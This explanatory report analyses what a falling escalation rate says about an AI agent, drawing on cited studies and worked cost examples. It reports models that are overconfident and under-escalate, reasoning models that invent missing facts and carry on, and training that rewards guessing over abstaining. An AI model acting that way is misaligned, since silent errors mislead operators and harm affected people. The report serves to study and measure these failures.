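# What a falling escalation rate says about an AI agent's competence

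## Why one falling number has several explanations

An AI agent is a software system, usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as looking up an order, editing a file, or approving a refund. Most organisations that deploy an agent let it escalate when it is unsure, which means passing the case to a person, asking for help, or declining to act. The escalation rate is the share of all cases that the agent escalates. A case that it completes without escalating is a handled case.

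Operators like to see the escalation rate fall because every escalation takes up somebody's time. A drop from 20% to 10% may mean that the agent has got better at its job, but the rate would also drop if the agent had become overconfident, if a software update had made it less cautious, if customers had started sending it easier cases, or if somebody had changed what the dashboard counts. An operator who believes the agent has improved will give it more freedom, which is the wrong thing to do if it has merely become overconfident.

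The escalation rate leaves out silent errors, which are handled cases that the agent got wrong. Nobody notices these errors when they happen because no human is looking, so somebody has to measure the silent error rate, the share of handled cases that are wrong. A reviewer can check a random sample of handled cases (an audit sample). An analyst can compare handled cases with what happened later, such as a repeat complaint, a reverted change or a crash (an outcome check). A tester can insert cases already known to need a human and see whether the agent escalates them (a seeded test).

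### Three kinds of stop

Agent logs often don't distinguish between the agent choosing to stop, a fixed rule stopping it, and a human interrupting it. Only the first reflects the agent's own judgement.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use its models and its coding agent Claude Code, gives a workable test for whether an agent chose to stop, which is whether it sought guidance when it could have carried on by itself. The reasons for stopping vary. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) separates ambiguity, where a case could go either way, from novelty, where the case is unlike what the model learned from. Some reasons have little to do with the agent's ability. Under the *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed set of rules for joint work between people and agents, an agent that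 abstains gives a category such as insufficient evidence, policy conflict or authority boundary, and a high count may point to missing tools or unclear policies. In Claude Code, 12% of the agent's stops were requests for missing credentials, tokens or access, according to a classification Anthropic had Claude make. If the user provides these beforehand, those stops disappear without the agent becoming a better programmer.

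A typical fixed rule is "escalate after 20 iterations". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls such rules brittle because a task that needs 50 iterations goes to a human too early, while an agent stuck on a task that should take 5 carries on until the 20th. The rule doesn't depend on how likely the agent is to be right. Some systems combine judgement with rules. In the customer-service agent of *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026), routing signals propose a handoff to a human, then a deterministic policy decides whether it goes ahead, keeping track of earlier clarifications and handoff requests. An engineer can therefore change the handoff rate by editing the policy, without changing the model.

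Human interruptions depend on the human as much as on the agent. Anthropic found that people new to Claude Code interrupted it in 5% of turns and experienced users in around 9%, even though the experienced users more often let it run without approving each action. The higher rate probably doesn't mean that the agent works worse for experts. It is easier to mistake a low rate for competence. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) proposes a scheme in which an agent earns more autonomy as humans correct it less often, but acknowledges that a low correction rate can mean either that the agent is competent or that the reviewer has stopped checking carefully. The paper therefore recommends that operators monitor the reviewers too, with periodic seeded checks. If an operator adds interruptions and escalations into one figure for "human involvement", that figure may fall because bored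 staff are checking less carefully.

### When an agent should escalate

In a simple model of when an agent chooses to stop, the agent estimates its chance of being right and escalates if the estimate is below a threshold. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) apply this model to language-model agents and work out where the threshold should be.

Let p be the chance that the agent is right, c the cost of one escalation (mostly the human's time) and w the cost of one error, with w larger than c. A correct action costs nothing. If the agent escalates, the cost is c for certain. If it acts, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × w. Escalating is cheaper when

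c < (1 − p) × w, which rearranges to p < 1 − c/w.

So the cost-minimising threshold is 1 minus the cost of escalating divided by the cost of an error. If an error costs four times as much as an escalation, the threshold is 1 − 1/4, or 75%. At 75% confidence, the agent has a one-in-four chance of an error that costs four units, so the expected cost of acting is one unit, the same as escalating. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests 0.9 for a medical agent and 0.5 for one that summarises content. By the formula, those thresholds imply that a medical error costs ten times as much as an escalation and a bad summary twice as much.

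The idea is older than language models. Chow (1957), working on machines that read printed characters, gave separate weights to errors, rejections and correct recognitions and looked for the best system under those weights. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) restates the rule Chow published in 1970, which says that if the penalty is 1 for an error and c for a rejection, the machine should answer only when its probability of being correct exceeds 1 − c. If c is 0.2, the machine should answer whenever that probability is above 0.8, whether it is 0.88 or 0.96. An agent whose accuracy on the cases it handles rises from 88% to 96% has therefore eliminated two thirds of its silent errors, yet its escalation rate can stay the same.

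The formula assumes that the human who receives the case gets it right. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, drops that assumption for an agent that escalates to a stronger model, and the same algebra applies to a person. If the recipient is right with probability q, the expected loss from escalating is c + (1 − q) × w. The threshold then falls to q − c/w, because escalating is less useful when the recipient may also be wrong. If the recipient is right 90% of the time and an error is four times as bad as an escalation, the threshold is 65% instead of 75%.

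Both formulas also assume that the agent is calibrated, meaning that, for example, it is right in 80% of the cases where it estimates an 80% chance of being right. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju show that if every estimate is too high by some amount, the agent behaves like a calibrated agent whose threshold is lower by that amount. An agent that should escalate below 75% but overrates itself by ten points will escalate only when its actual chance of being right is below 65%. Expected cost rises with the size of the bias in either direction. Because overconfidence and a lower threshold produce the same decisions, telling them apart requires the agent's estimates and the outcomes as well as a log of its decisions.

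### What can lower the rate

The model leaves a fairly short list of reasons why an escalation rate might fall.

- The agent has become more accurate and knows it, so more cases clear an unchanged threshold.
- The agent has become overconfident: its estimates have gone up and its accuracy has not.
- The threshold has come down. Somebody may have decided this, or nobody may have. A change that nobody decided on, for instance after a model update or further training, is threshold drift, and it can be large, because real models differ widely in the thresholds they apply.
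- The task mix has become easier. The task mix is the proportion of easy and hard cases, or of different kinds of case, that reach the agent.
- The count or the route has changed. The dashboard may have stopped counting clarifying questions, or a menu may now send difficult customers straight to a person before the agent sees them.

Several of these can happen together. In one test, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju switched on extended thinking for a small model, Qwen3.5-9B. Its predictions became more accurate, but it also escalated less than it should have, and it chose correctly between acting and escalating in about the same share of cases (62.0% before, 61.9% after).

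A lower threshold can be correct. If the price of reviewers' time doubles and the cost of errors stays the same, the ratio of error cost to escalation cost falls from four to two, and the right threshold falls from 75% to 50%. The agent should then escalate less and accept more errors. An agent under-escalates when it handles cases it should have sent to a human, given the chance and cost of an error, so diagnosing under-escalation requires some idea of both.

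Competence can also push the rate up. *CHAP* gives the example of a customer with two active orders who mentions cancelling only one of them. An agent that notices the ambiguity will ask about it. A sloppier agent that never looked up the second order has nothing to ask, so it will have the lower escalation rate.

*Curriculum Brain* (Tamboli, Maddala and Minhaj, 2026) describes a real system whose escalation rate fell sharply, mostly for reasons other than greater competence. The system uses language-model agents to turn school curriculum documents into lists of concepts and skills, one chapter per run. Each draft goes through two automatic checks. The system retries after a failure and escalates to a human when it cannot resolve the chapter. It escalated 84.2% of the first 76 runs and 8.5% of the next 165.

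A single configuration change between the two periods altered nine things at once. All 64 early escalations were forced stops, which happened when the system had used up its limit of three attempts. The change raised the limit to six. When Tamboli and colleagues applied the old limit to the later runs, the escalation rate was 26.1%, so the extra attempts account for about a quarter of the fall. First drafts had not improved, covering on average 40% of the expected concepts before the change and 31% after it. The team had also upgraded the model that writes the drafts, which most people would have credited for the fall, so it re-ran twelve mathematics chapters with the old and new models and held everything else fixed. The new model did no better. An easier mix of tasks doesn't explain the fall either, because the rate fell within mathematics alone and within every school grade.

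The remaining possible explanations are the judging and the mechanics of the retry loop. The team had rewritten one of the two checks, and the share of drafts that failed it dropped from 77.6% to 30.7%. A different model was also doing the checking. Tamboli and colleagues call these explanations untested and don't attribute any of the fall to learning. They also had no outside standard to compare the finished lists with, so they couldn't tell whether the silent error rate rose or fell.

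### Three ways from 20% to 10%

Suppose an agent receives 10,000 cases. Of these, 8,000 are routine, and it gets 99% of them right. The other 2,000 are hard, and it gets 60% right. It escalates 5% of the routine cases and 80% of the hard ones.

The agent therefore escalates 400 routine cases and 1,600 hard ones, a total of 2,000, or 20% of all cases. It handles the remaining 7,600 routine cases and gets 1% of them wrong, which is 76 silent errors. It also handles the remaining 400 hard cases and gets 40% of them wrong, which is 160 more. The total is 236 silent errors in 8,000 handled cases.

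Suppose the escalation rate now falls to 10%, in one of three ways. In A, the agent's accuracy on hard cases rises to 95%, and it escalates only 30% of them. In B, it also escalates only 30% of hard cases, but its accuracy on hard cases is still 60%. In C, the agent behaves as before, but only 667 of the 10,000 cases are now hard.

| | Hard cases | Accuracy on hard cases | Hard cases escalated | Escalation rate | Handled cases | Silent errors | Silent error rate |
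|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2,000 | 60% | 80% | 20% | 8,000 | 236 | 3.0% |
| A: more accurate | 2,000 | 95% | 30% | 10% | 9,000 | 146 | 1.6% |
| B: less cautious | 2,000 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 9,000 | 636 | 7.1% |
| C: easier task mix | 667 | 60% | 80% | 10% | 9,000 | about 142 | 1.6% |

All three scenarios have the same escalation rate. Counting silent errors identifies B, where they have nearly tripled, but doesn't separate A from C. The unimproved agent in C makes four fewer silent errors than the improved agent in A, a gap far too small for any realistic audit sample to detect. The difference between A and C matters once the hard cases come back. Scenario C then returns to 20% escalations and 236 silent errors, and the results will be a good deal worse if someone has meanwhile cut the review team or given the agent more freedom because of the good numbers. To tell A from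 C, the operator has to look at hard cases separately. In A the agent escalates 30% of them and gets 5% of the rest wrong, while in C it escalates 80% and gets 40% of the rest wrong.

Whether B is a mistake depends on how bad an error is relative to an escalation. Compared with the starting point, B avoids 1,000 escalations but adds 400 errors, so it is an improvement if an error is less than 2.5 times as bad as an escalation. A ratio of 2.5 puts the threshold at 60%, which is the agent's accuracy on hard cases. If an error is four times as bad, as in the earlier example, the weighted total (counting each escalation as 1 and each error as 4) rises from 2,944 to 3,544, even though the humans have half as much to do.

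Low escalation with many silent errors also occurs in practice. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) tested an agent that investigates suspected fraud on 60 cases, and it reached the correct verdict in 39. The study then applied a rule that sent a case to a human mainly when the agent contradicted a separate classifier whose score was clear-cut. The rule escalated two cases, a rate of 3.3%. The agent had got both wrong, so precision, the share of escalations that were needed, was 100%. Recall, the share of cases needing a human that were escalated, was only 2 out of 21, assuming every case the agent got wrong needed a human. The agent got 67.2% of the other 58 cases right, hardly more than the 65.0% it managed without escalation. Someone who saw only the 3.3% escalation rate could have thought the agent was doing well. The sample was small and artificially balanced, and the study added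 the rule after the results were in, so these figures are weak evidence about live fraud work.

The table is based on the simplifying assumption that, within each type of case, whether the agent escalates is unrelated to whether it would have been right. Real agents should do better than that, since the purpose of escalating is to hand off the cases they would get wrong. Before the fall, the agent would have got 800 of the 2,000 hard cases wrong, and it kept 400. Those 400 could have included anywhere from 0 to 400 silent errors, depending on which cases it kept. The table's figure of 160 is the number expected if it chose at random. In B, even perfect sorting would leave at least 200 silent errors, because the agent keeps 1,400 hard cases and can be right on at most 1,200 of them.

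*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much sorting matters. The study ran 16 agent systems on 750 audits of patient records. Each agent gave a verdict and a stated confidence, and verdicts below a confidence threshold went to a human reviewer, whose reliability could be measured or assumed. Two of the systems were almost equally accurate without review, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To reach 76% reliability for agent and human together, the first needed human review of 39.2% of cases and the second 29.6%. The paper attributes such gaps to how well the available signal, here the stated confidence, identifies the cases that need a human. An operator who replaced the first system with the second would see escalations fall by almost ten percentage points, with accuracy practically unchanged and the reliability target still met. The second system is better at knowing when to ask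 but not at doing the work, an improvement that none of the three rows in the table describes.

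## Models of similar accuracy that escalate at very different rates

Replacing the model behind an agent can change how sure the agent has to be before it acts, even when the new model is no better at the work. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, whose cost formula appears above, measured how large this change can be. They tested eight language models, two from each of four families. The models predicted whether a hotel guest would keep or cancel a booking, whether a lender would approve a loan application, whether crowd workers would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate higher. A prediction counted as correct if it matched what the people in the dataset had done.

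Each test had two turns. In the first, the model read the case, gave a one-sentence reason and made its prediction. In the second, it saw its prediction and chose to implement it or escalate to a human. The basic version of the prompt gave no information about costs.

If one model escalates 20% of cases and another 60%, the first may estimate that it is right more often, or it may have a lower confidence threshold for acting without escalating. To distinguish these explanations, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju added an accuracy signal to the prompt. The signal was a sentence reporting a pattern that a decision tree (a simple statistical model that sorts cases by their features) had found in the same dataset, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. A model that follows the signal can then estimate how often it will be right in such cases. Every model gets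 the same figure, so any remaining difference in escalation should come from the threshold, provided the models accept the figure as accurate.

The researchers ran 250 cases for each condition. For each model, they fitted a straight line relating escalation rate to accuracy across the conditions. The model's implicit threshold is the accuracy at which this line crosses 50% escalation.

| Model | Implicit threshold |
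|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% |

A threshold over 100% means that the fitted escalation rate never falls to 50%, so the model would escalate most cases even if it were certain to be right. Larger models are not consistently more or less cautious. The larger Qwen model has a threshold 25 points higher than the smaller one, while GPT-5-mini's is 38 points lower than that of the smaller GPT-5-nano. All eight models escalated less as accuracy rose, but several of the curves went up and down along the way, so a single threshold simplifies a model's behavior. These thresholds are the models' defaults, and none is wrong in itself, because the prompt didn't specify how serious an error would be.

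### Recovering a model's estimate of itself

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then removed the signal, so each model had to rely on its own estimate of its accuracy. Suppose a model escalates 30% of cases when the signal gives its accuracy as 85%. If it also escalates 30% without a signal, it is behaving as if it were right 85% of the time. If its true accuracy is 75%, it overestimates its accuracy by ten percentage points.

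By this method, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition, or 66%. Their average accuracy was between 75% and 80%, while their average estimates of their own accuracy ranged from 76% for Llama 3.3 70B to 97% for Mixtral 8x7B. These estimates didn't predict the models' escalation thresholds. Mixtral 8x7B, for example, escalated most of the time despite having the highest average estimate.

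GPT-5-mini looks well calibrated on average, with a self-estimate of 80% and an actual accuracy of 78%, but these averages hide large errors in individual conditions. Its self-estimate ranged from 38 points too low on loan applications to 27 points too high on toxic comments. If a company moved the model from loan applications to toxic comments, escalations could fall simply because the model had gone from underconfident to overconfident.

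The self-estimates are less certain than the thresholds. The method assumes that removing the signal changes only the model's confidence, and it estimates that confidence from a noisy curve. Where the curve is nearly flat, a small change in the escalation rate causes a large change in the estimate.

### What a model swap does to the rate

The measured thresholds can be used to estimate what an operator would see after a swap. This example uses 1,000 cases and several models that are equally good at them. Each model is right 95% of the time on 300 cases, 85% on another 300, 70% on 200 and 50% on the last 200, so any of them would get 780 right if it handled everything. The example also assumes that each model knows these chances exactly and escalates every case where its chance of being right is below its threshold. The last two columns count each escalation as 1 and each error as either 4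 or 10.

| Model and threshold | Escalation rate | Silent errors | Silent error rate | Cost if an error is 4 | Cost if an error is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano, 91% | 70% | 15 | 5% | 760 | 850 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, 81% | 40% | 60 | 10% | 640 | 1,000 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, 56% | 20% | 120 | 15% | 680 | 1,400 |
| GPT-5-mini, 53% | 20% | 120 | 15% | 680 | 1,400 |

An operator who replaces GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini sees the escalation rate drop from 70% to 20%, although by construction the new model is no more accurate. Silent errors increase eightfold. The swap still saves money if an error is four times as bad as an escalation, but loses a lot if it is ten times as bad. Moving from the small Qwen model to the large one doubles the escalation rate, so someone watching only that rate could think the large model is worse. Real models have less sharp escalation thresholds and misjudge their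 chances of being right, so the actual rates would differ from those in the table.

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave several models 1,000 four-choice factual questions, first without and then with the option to abstain. They measured confidence in the first round from the probability each model assigned to its chosen answer, and used a separate set of questions to correct for overconfidence. Without the option to abstain, GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right and Gemma 3 27B got 55.1%. With it, GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions and Gemma on only 27.2%, although Gemma should have abstained more if abstention depended only on ability. The estimated confidence thresholds for answering were about 77% for GPT-4o and 38% for Gemma.

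Replacing GPT-4o with Gemma on these questions would therefore cut abstentions from 566 to 272 and raise silent errors from 134 to 312. The escalation rate would halve even though Gemma is the worse model. If a human answers every escalated question correctly, the swap is worthwhile only when an error is less than about 1.7 times as bad as an escalation.

Kumaran and colleagues also changed Gemma's confidence directly. They calculated the average difference between the model's internal activity on high-confidence and low-confidence questions, then added it to or subtracted it from the model's activity as it answered. Gemma abstained on 28.2% of the questions without the intervention, 7.0% at the strongest push towards confidence and 66.5% at the strongest push away from it, although it had learned nothing new. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was 53.7% at the confident extreme and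 59.2% at the cautious one. The researchers estimated that about two thirds of the effect came from the change in confidence and about a quarter from a change in the decision rule. This is the most direct evidence that overconfidence alone can lower an escalation rate, though it comes from a single model and an artificial intervention.

### Attempts to correct the threshold

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also tried to make the models' decisions reflect how bad an error is relative to an escalation. They assumed that an error is four times as bad, so a model should escalate in conditions where accuracy is below 75% and act in the others. They then counted how often the models did so, with and without a sentence in the prompt stating this ratio, and with little reasoning or more.

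| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| With the cost of an error | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| With more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| With both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

With extra reasoning alone, the Qwen model predicted better and escalated less, but its escalation decisions did not improve. An operator who saw only the first two changes would naturally conclude that the agent had become more competent, which was true only of its predictions. When the prompt also stated the cost, the model could weigh its accuracy against it. The runs with extra reasoning used only 50 cases per condition, so differences of a few points in the table mean little.

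Fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, worked better still. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers showing how to read the accuracy from the signal, multiply the error rate by the cost of an error and compare the result with the cost of escalating. The examples covered three of the four datasets and cost ratios from 2 to 50. The trained model made nearly perfect escalation decisions, including on the film ratings, which it had not seen in training.

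Without the signal, the model's score fell from 100% to about 84% on the two datasets, bookings and loans. It still did the arithmetic correctly but made up the accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%. At a cost ratio of 50 this hardly matters, because the threshold is 98% and any figure in that range leads to an escalation, which is nearly always right. At a ratio of 4 the threshold is 75%, so the same made-up figures lead the model to act almost every time, and its decisions were right in only 48% to 68% of cases. The training had taught it to apply the rule but not to estimate its own accuracy, and a deployed agent is seldom given that estimate.

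Shaikh reaches a similar conclusion from theory. His proofs relate the excess cost of an escalation policy to errors in the agent's estimate of success, and he argues that improving the estimate matters more than refining the rule that uses it. He proposes learning the estimate from past runs whose outcomes are known. In his first test, a small coding model could hand over to a larger one partway through an answer. The results confirmed two of the three predictions he had made in advance.

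Other evidence weighs against relying on the prompt. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, let ten models answer or abstain on exam questions. A correct answer earned one point, abstaining earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost between 0.1 and 100 points, with the penalty stated in the prompt. At a penalty of 10, a model should answer only if it is at least 91% sure. The models answered almost everything whatever the penalty, and explicitly telling them to base the decision on their confidence made no noticeable difference. GPT-5-mini was one of the ten, so the sentence about costs that helped it in the earlier experiment didn't help it here. A likely reason is that the earlier prompt also gave an accuracy figure to weigh against the costs, while here the model had to estimate its own, but neither study tested this.

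Wang and colleagues got better results by asking the model for its confidence, then using a fixed rule, rather than the model's own decision, to decide whether the answer counted. On the hardest exam, with penalties of 10 or more, this improved the scores of all ten models, but every score was still below zero, the score a model would have earned by abstaining on every question.

Such a rule can only be as good as the confidence it uses. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) measured how well models' stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, on a scale from 0.5 (no better than chance) to 1 (perfect separation). For models without extended reasoning, stated confidence scored between 0.51 and 0.68, while the probabilities the models assigned to their answers scored between 0.62 and 0.80. The models' decisions to abstain carried some information,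 since all of them abstained more often on questions they had got wrong than on questions they had got right.

### How far a measured threshold carries over

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju describe escalation behaviour as a property of the model that a company should measure before deploying it. But the measurement may not hold for other work. GPT-5-nano and Llama 4 Maverick, with thresholds above 90% in their experiment, were also among the ten models that kept answering exam questions under heavy penalties. The tasks differ in many ways. In the experiment, a model could hand the decision to a human, while in the exam it could only leave the answer blank. That difference may be enough to make the same model cautious in the experiment and reckless in the exam.

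In a fifth task, described in an appendix, six of the models predicted whom people would want a self-driving car to save in an unavoidable accident. Qwen3.5-9B was right in 61.2% of cases, above its threshold of 56%, so it should have escalated fewer than half of them, but it escalated 68.3%. The other five each escalated at least 84%. The accuracy signal made little difference to most of the six, though Llama 4 Maverick escalated 84.0% with it and 94.6% without it. In moral dilemmas, the subject seems to affect escalation more than the model's chance of being right does.

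Prompt wording also affects how often a model escalates. In another part of their study, Kumaran and colleagues told the models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a stated percentage. With the prompt written for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the stated threshold reached 80%, and on only 34.4% beyond that. The researchers then tried 20 paraphrases, and 13 produced more than 80% abstention when the stated threshold was 100%. An engineer who tidies up a prompt can therefore change the escalation rate a great deal by accident. GPT-4o responded to the stated thresholds, but loosely. On questions where its confidence was 80%, it abstained half the time even when told to abstain only if its confidence was below about 46%.

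The percentages in the table of thresholds are therefore a poor guide to what an agent will do at work. Nobody seems to have repeated the two-turn experiment, and none of the eight models is a current frontier model. All the tasks had two possible answers, whereas an agent that edits files or handles refunds makes a series of choices and can ask at any point. GPT-5-mini's figure is based on only three datasets because a content filter blocked the film ratings. There is better evidence that models differ widely in their thresholds, since Kumaran and colleagues found the same with different models, questions and confidence measures. In their study, abstention ranged from 27% to 82% across the four models they analysed. They left out a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, because it abstained on only 4% of the questions.

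## Training that raises accuracy and reduces abstention

The same round of training can make a model more accurate and less willing to say "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to how developers score models. The paper is about hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that language models state with confidence, but its argument applies to any system that can abstain. The same four researchers made the argument again in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026).

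### Why guessing pays

Most tests of language models award one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. With p again as the chance of being right, the expected score is p for answering and zero for abstaining, so guessing has the higher expected score whenever there is any chance of being right. For example, a random guess at someone's birthday has an expected score of 1/365 of a point.

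Now deduct k points for each wrong answer. The expected score for answering becomes

p − (1 − p) × k, which is above zero only when p > k/(1 + k).

With a penalty of 1, the model should answer when it is more than 50% sure. With a penalty of 3 the threshold is 75%, and with a penalty of 9 it is 90%. Kalai and colleagues propose that test designers start from the threshold t, state it in the question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for an error. (For a threshold of 75% their paper prints a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.)

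Without a penalty, the threshold is zero. In the formula from the start of this report, 1 − c/w, this means that w equals c, so an error is no worse than an escalation. Ordinary accuracy scoring treats the two as equally bad, though few operators would agree to that.

The choice of score can change which model ranks higher, as the 1,000 cases from the model-swap example show. A model that answers all of them gets 780 right and 220 wrong. An equally able model that abstains when its confidence is below 75% gets 540 right and 60 wrong, and abstains on 400. The first model scores higher on accuracy, 780 to 540. If each correct answer earns one point and each error loses three, the second scores higher, 360 to 120.

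Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit. A developer who picks the model version with the best benchmark results will therefore tend to pick one that guesses.

Reinforcement learning can apply the same scoring to the model directly. The model attempts a problem several times, and training makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. A common method called GRPO scores each attempt relative to its group by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose a model attempts a problem eight times and is right twice, wrong three times and abstains three times, with only right answers earning a point. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer scores +1.73 and each of the other attempts scores −0.58. Training then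 discourages the abstentions exactly as much as the errors. If all eight attempts had earned nothing, there would be no difference to learn from, so the pressure against abstaining comes from problems where a guess sometimes works.

### Similar accuracy, very different error rates

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post that accompanied the first paper, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge. The last row of the table can be calculated from the other three.

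| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions answered | 54% | 76% |

o4-mini is slightly more accurate, with two more right answers per hundred questions, but it also gives 49 more wrong ones. If a human correctly answers every question that either model escalates, o4-mini is the better choice only when an error is less than about 1.04 times as bad as an escalation.

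The more cautious model still guesses too much for most purposes. If each correct answer earns one point and each error loses one, it scores −4 per hundred questions, below the zero it would get by abstaining on all of them. On the same scale, o4-mini scores −51.

The older model is o4-mini, so this update raised the abstention rate. OpenAI's post doesn't explain what changed in training, and the models surely differ in more than how often they guess. The comparison is good evidence that similar accuracy scores can hide a large difference in abstention, but it can't show which part of the training caused that difference.

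### What reasoning training does to abstention

Better evidence about the cause comes from comparing a model before and after a particular kind of training. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for reasoning models, which developers train to write out their working before they answer. The benchmark combines 20 datasets and contains more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer outright. Some have no known answer, rest on a false premise, depend on personal opinion or concern events after the model's training. Others leave out essential information, such as a dog's weight when its owner asks how much to give of a medicine dosed by weight. For mathematics and science, the researchers deleted everything before the final question in existing problems.

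A smaller language model, Llama 3.1 8B, classified each response as an abstention or not. The definition was broad, so pointing out missing information or adding a caveat counted, as well as a plain "I don't know". The main score, abstention recall, is the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstained. The classifier was right on 88% of a human-labelled sample, but the responses in that sample came from two models without reasoning training, so the classifier's accuracy on reasoning models is less certain.

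Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the instruction-tuned models they were built from: DeepSeek R1 Distill with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B. The models in each pair share an architecture and original training data, so they differ mainly in the later reasoning training. The reasoning models' abstention recall was 24% lower on average, and it fell even in mathematics and science, where they had become more accurate. When a question lacked a necessary fact, they often made one up and carried on.

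Giving a model more time to think didn't fix this. The researchers cut off s1.1's reasoning at five points between 512 and 4,096 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Accuracy rose with longer budgets, while abstention recall stayed flat on one set of mathematics problems and fell on another. DeepSeek R1 Distill followed the same pattern, though results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed. The written reasoning contained more expressions of doubt, but a definite answer still tended to follow. This resembles the earlier Qwen3.5-9B result, where extra reasoning improved predictions but not escalation decisions.

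The developers of the Tülu 3 models released a version from each stage of training, so the stages can be compared. Training on example answers and then on human preferences raised abstention recall for most kinds of question. The final stage, reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check, lowered recall. For questions with missing context, recall had already dropped sharply in the first stage, possibly because the examples contained few such questions.

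Reasoning does not always reduce abstention. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* reported that the company's early reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, declined to answer more often than gpt-4o-mini and gpt-4o. OpenAI suggested that they might be using their reasoning to recognise what they didn't know. The effect of reasoning on abstention probably depends on what the training rewarded.

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) tested the effect of the reward. They trained four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, giving one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know, but on a solvable problem that reply scored no more than a wrong answer. Refusals on unanswerable questions fell by more than 80% in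 some cases. On three sets of such questions, the trained models refused between 0% and 16% of the time. All the training problems had answers, so the models had apparently carried the habit of answering over to unanswerable questions.

### Training that restores abstention

Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and rewarded the answer "I don't know" on those. Another model, o3-mini, wrote these versions, for instance by deleting a number needed for the solution. Two of the researchers checked a sample and found that about 87% were unanswerable. Llama 3.1 8B refused 0% of held-out problems of this kind after ordinary training and 75% after training on the mixed data. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the rates were 2% and 90%. The effect carried over to factual questions, although the added examples were all mathematics.

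Accuracy on solvable problems mostly fell by 5 percentage points or less, but it fell by up to 10 on a set of 40 competition problems. The smallest model also lost accuracy, yet its refusal rate on the held-out problems rose only from 0% to 1%.

Some of the lost accuracy may come from refusing problems that the model could have solved. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) measured this directly in *Abstain-R1*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on worked examples, then used reinforcement learning with questions of which about 30% were unanswerable. On an unanswerable question, "I don't know" earned 0.3 points, and correctly explaining what was missing earned another 0.7. On an answerable question, a right answer earned one point, a wrong one earned nothing, and "I don't know" lost a point.

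The first three columns of figures below are their results. The last two apply those results to 1,000 questions, 100 of them unanswerable, and count every answer to an unanswerable question as an error.

| Version | Answerable: right | Answerable: "I don't know" | Unanswerable: "I don't know" | Escalation rate | Silent errors per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 18% | 382 |
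| Trained without unanswerable questions | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% | 1% | 384 |
| Abstain-R1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 25% | 234 |
| Abstain-R1, no penalty for needless refusals | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% | 41% | 177 |

The version trained without unanswerable questions abstains less than half as often as before on questions with no answer, but it would look good both on a dashboard and in an audit. Escalations drop from 18% to 1%, and much of that drop reflects real competence, since the model now answers far more of the answerable questions correctly. An audit sample would show the silent error rate falling from 47% to 39%, because the number of silent errors is almost unchanged while the number of handled cases has grown. A seeded test made up of unanswerable questions would reveal the decline in abstention.

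The bottom two rows differ only in the reward's penalty for needless refusals. Removing it raises the escalation rate from 25% to 41% and reduces silent errors by about a quarter, but the share of answerable questions answered correctly drops by 11 points.

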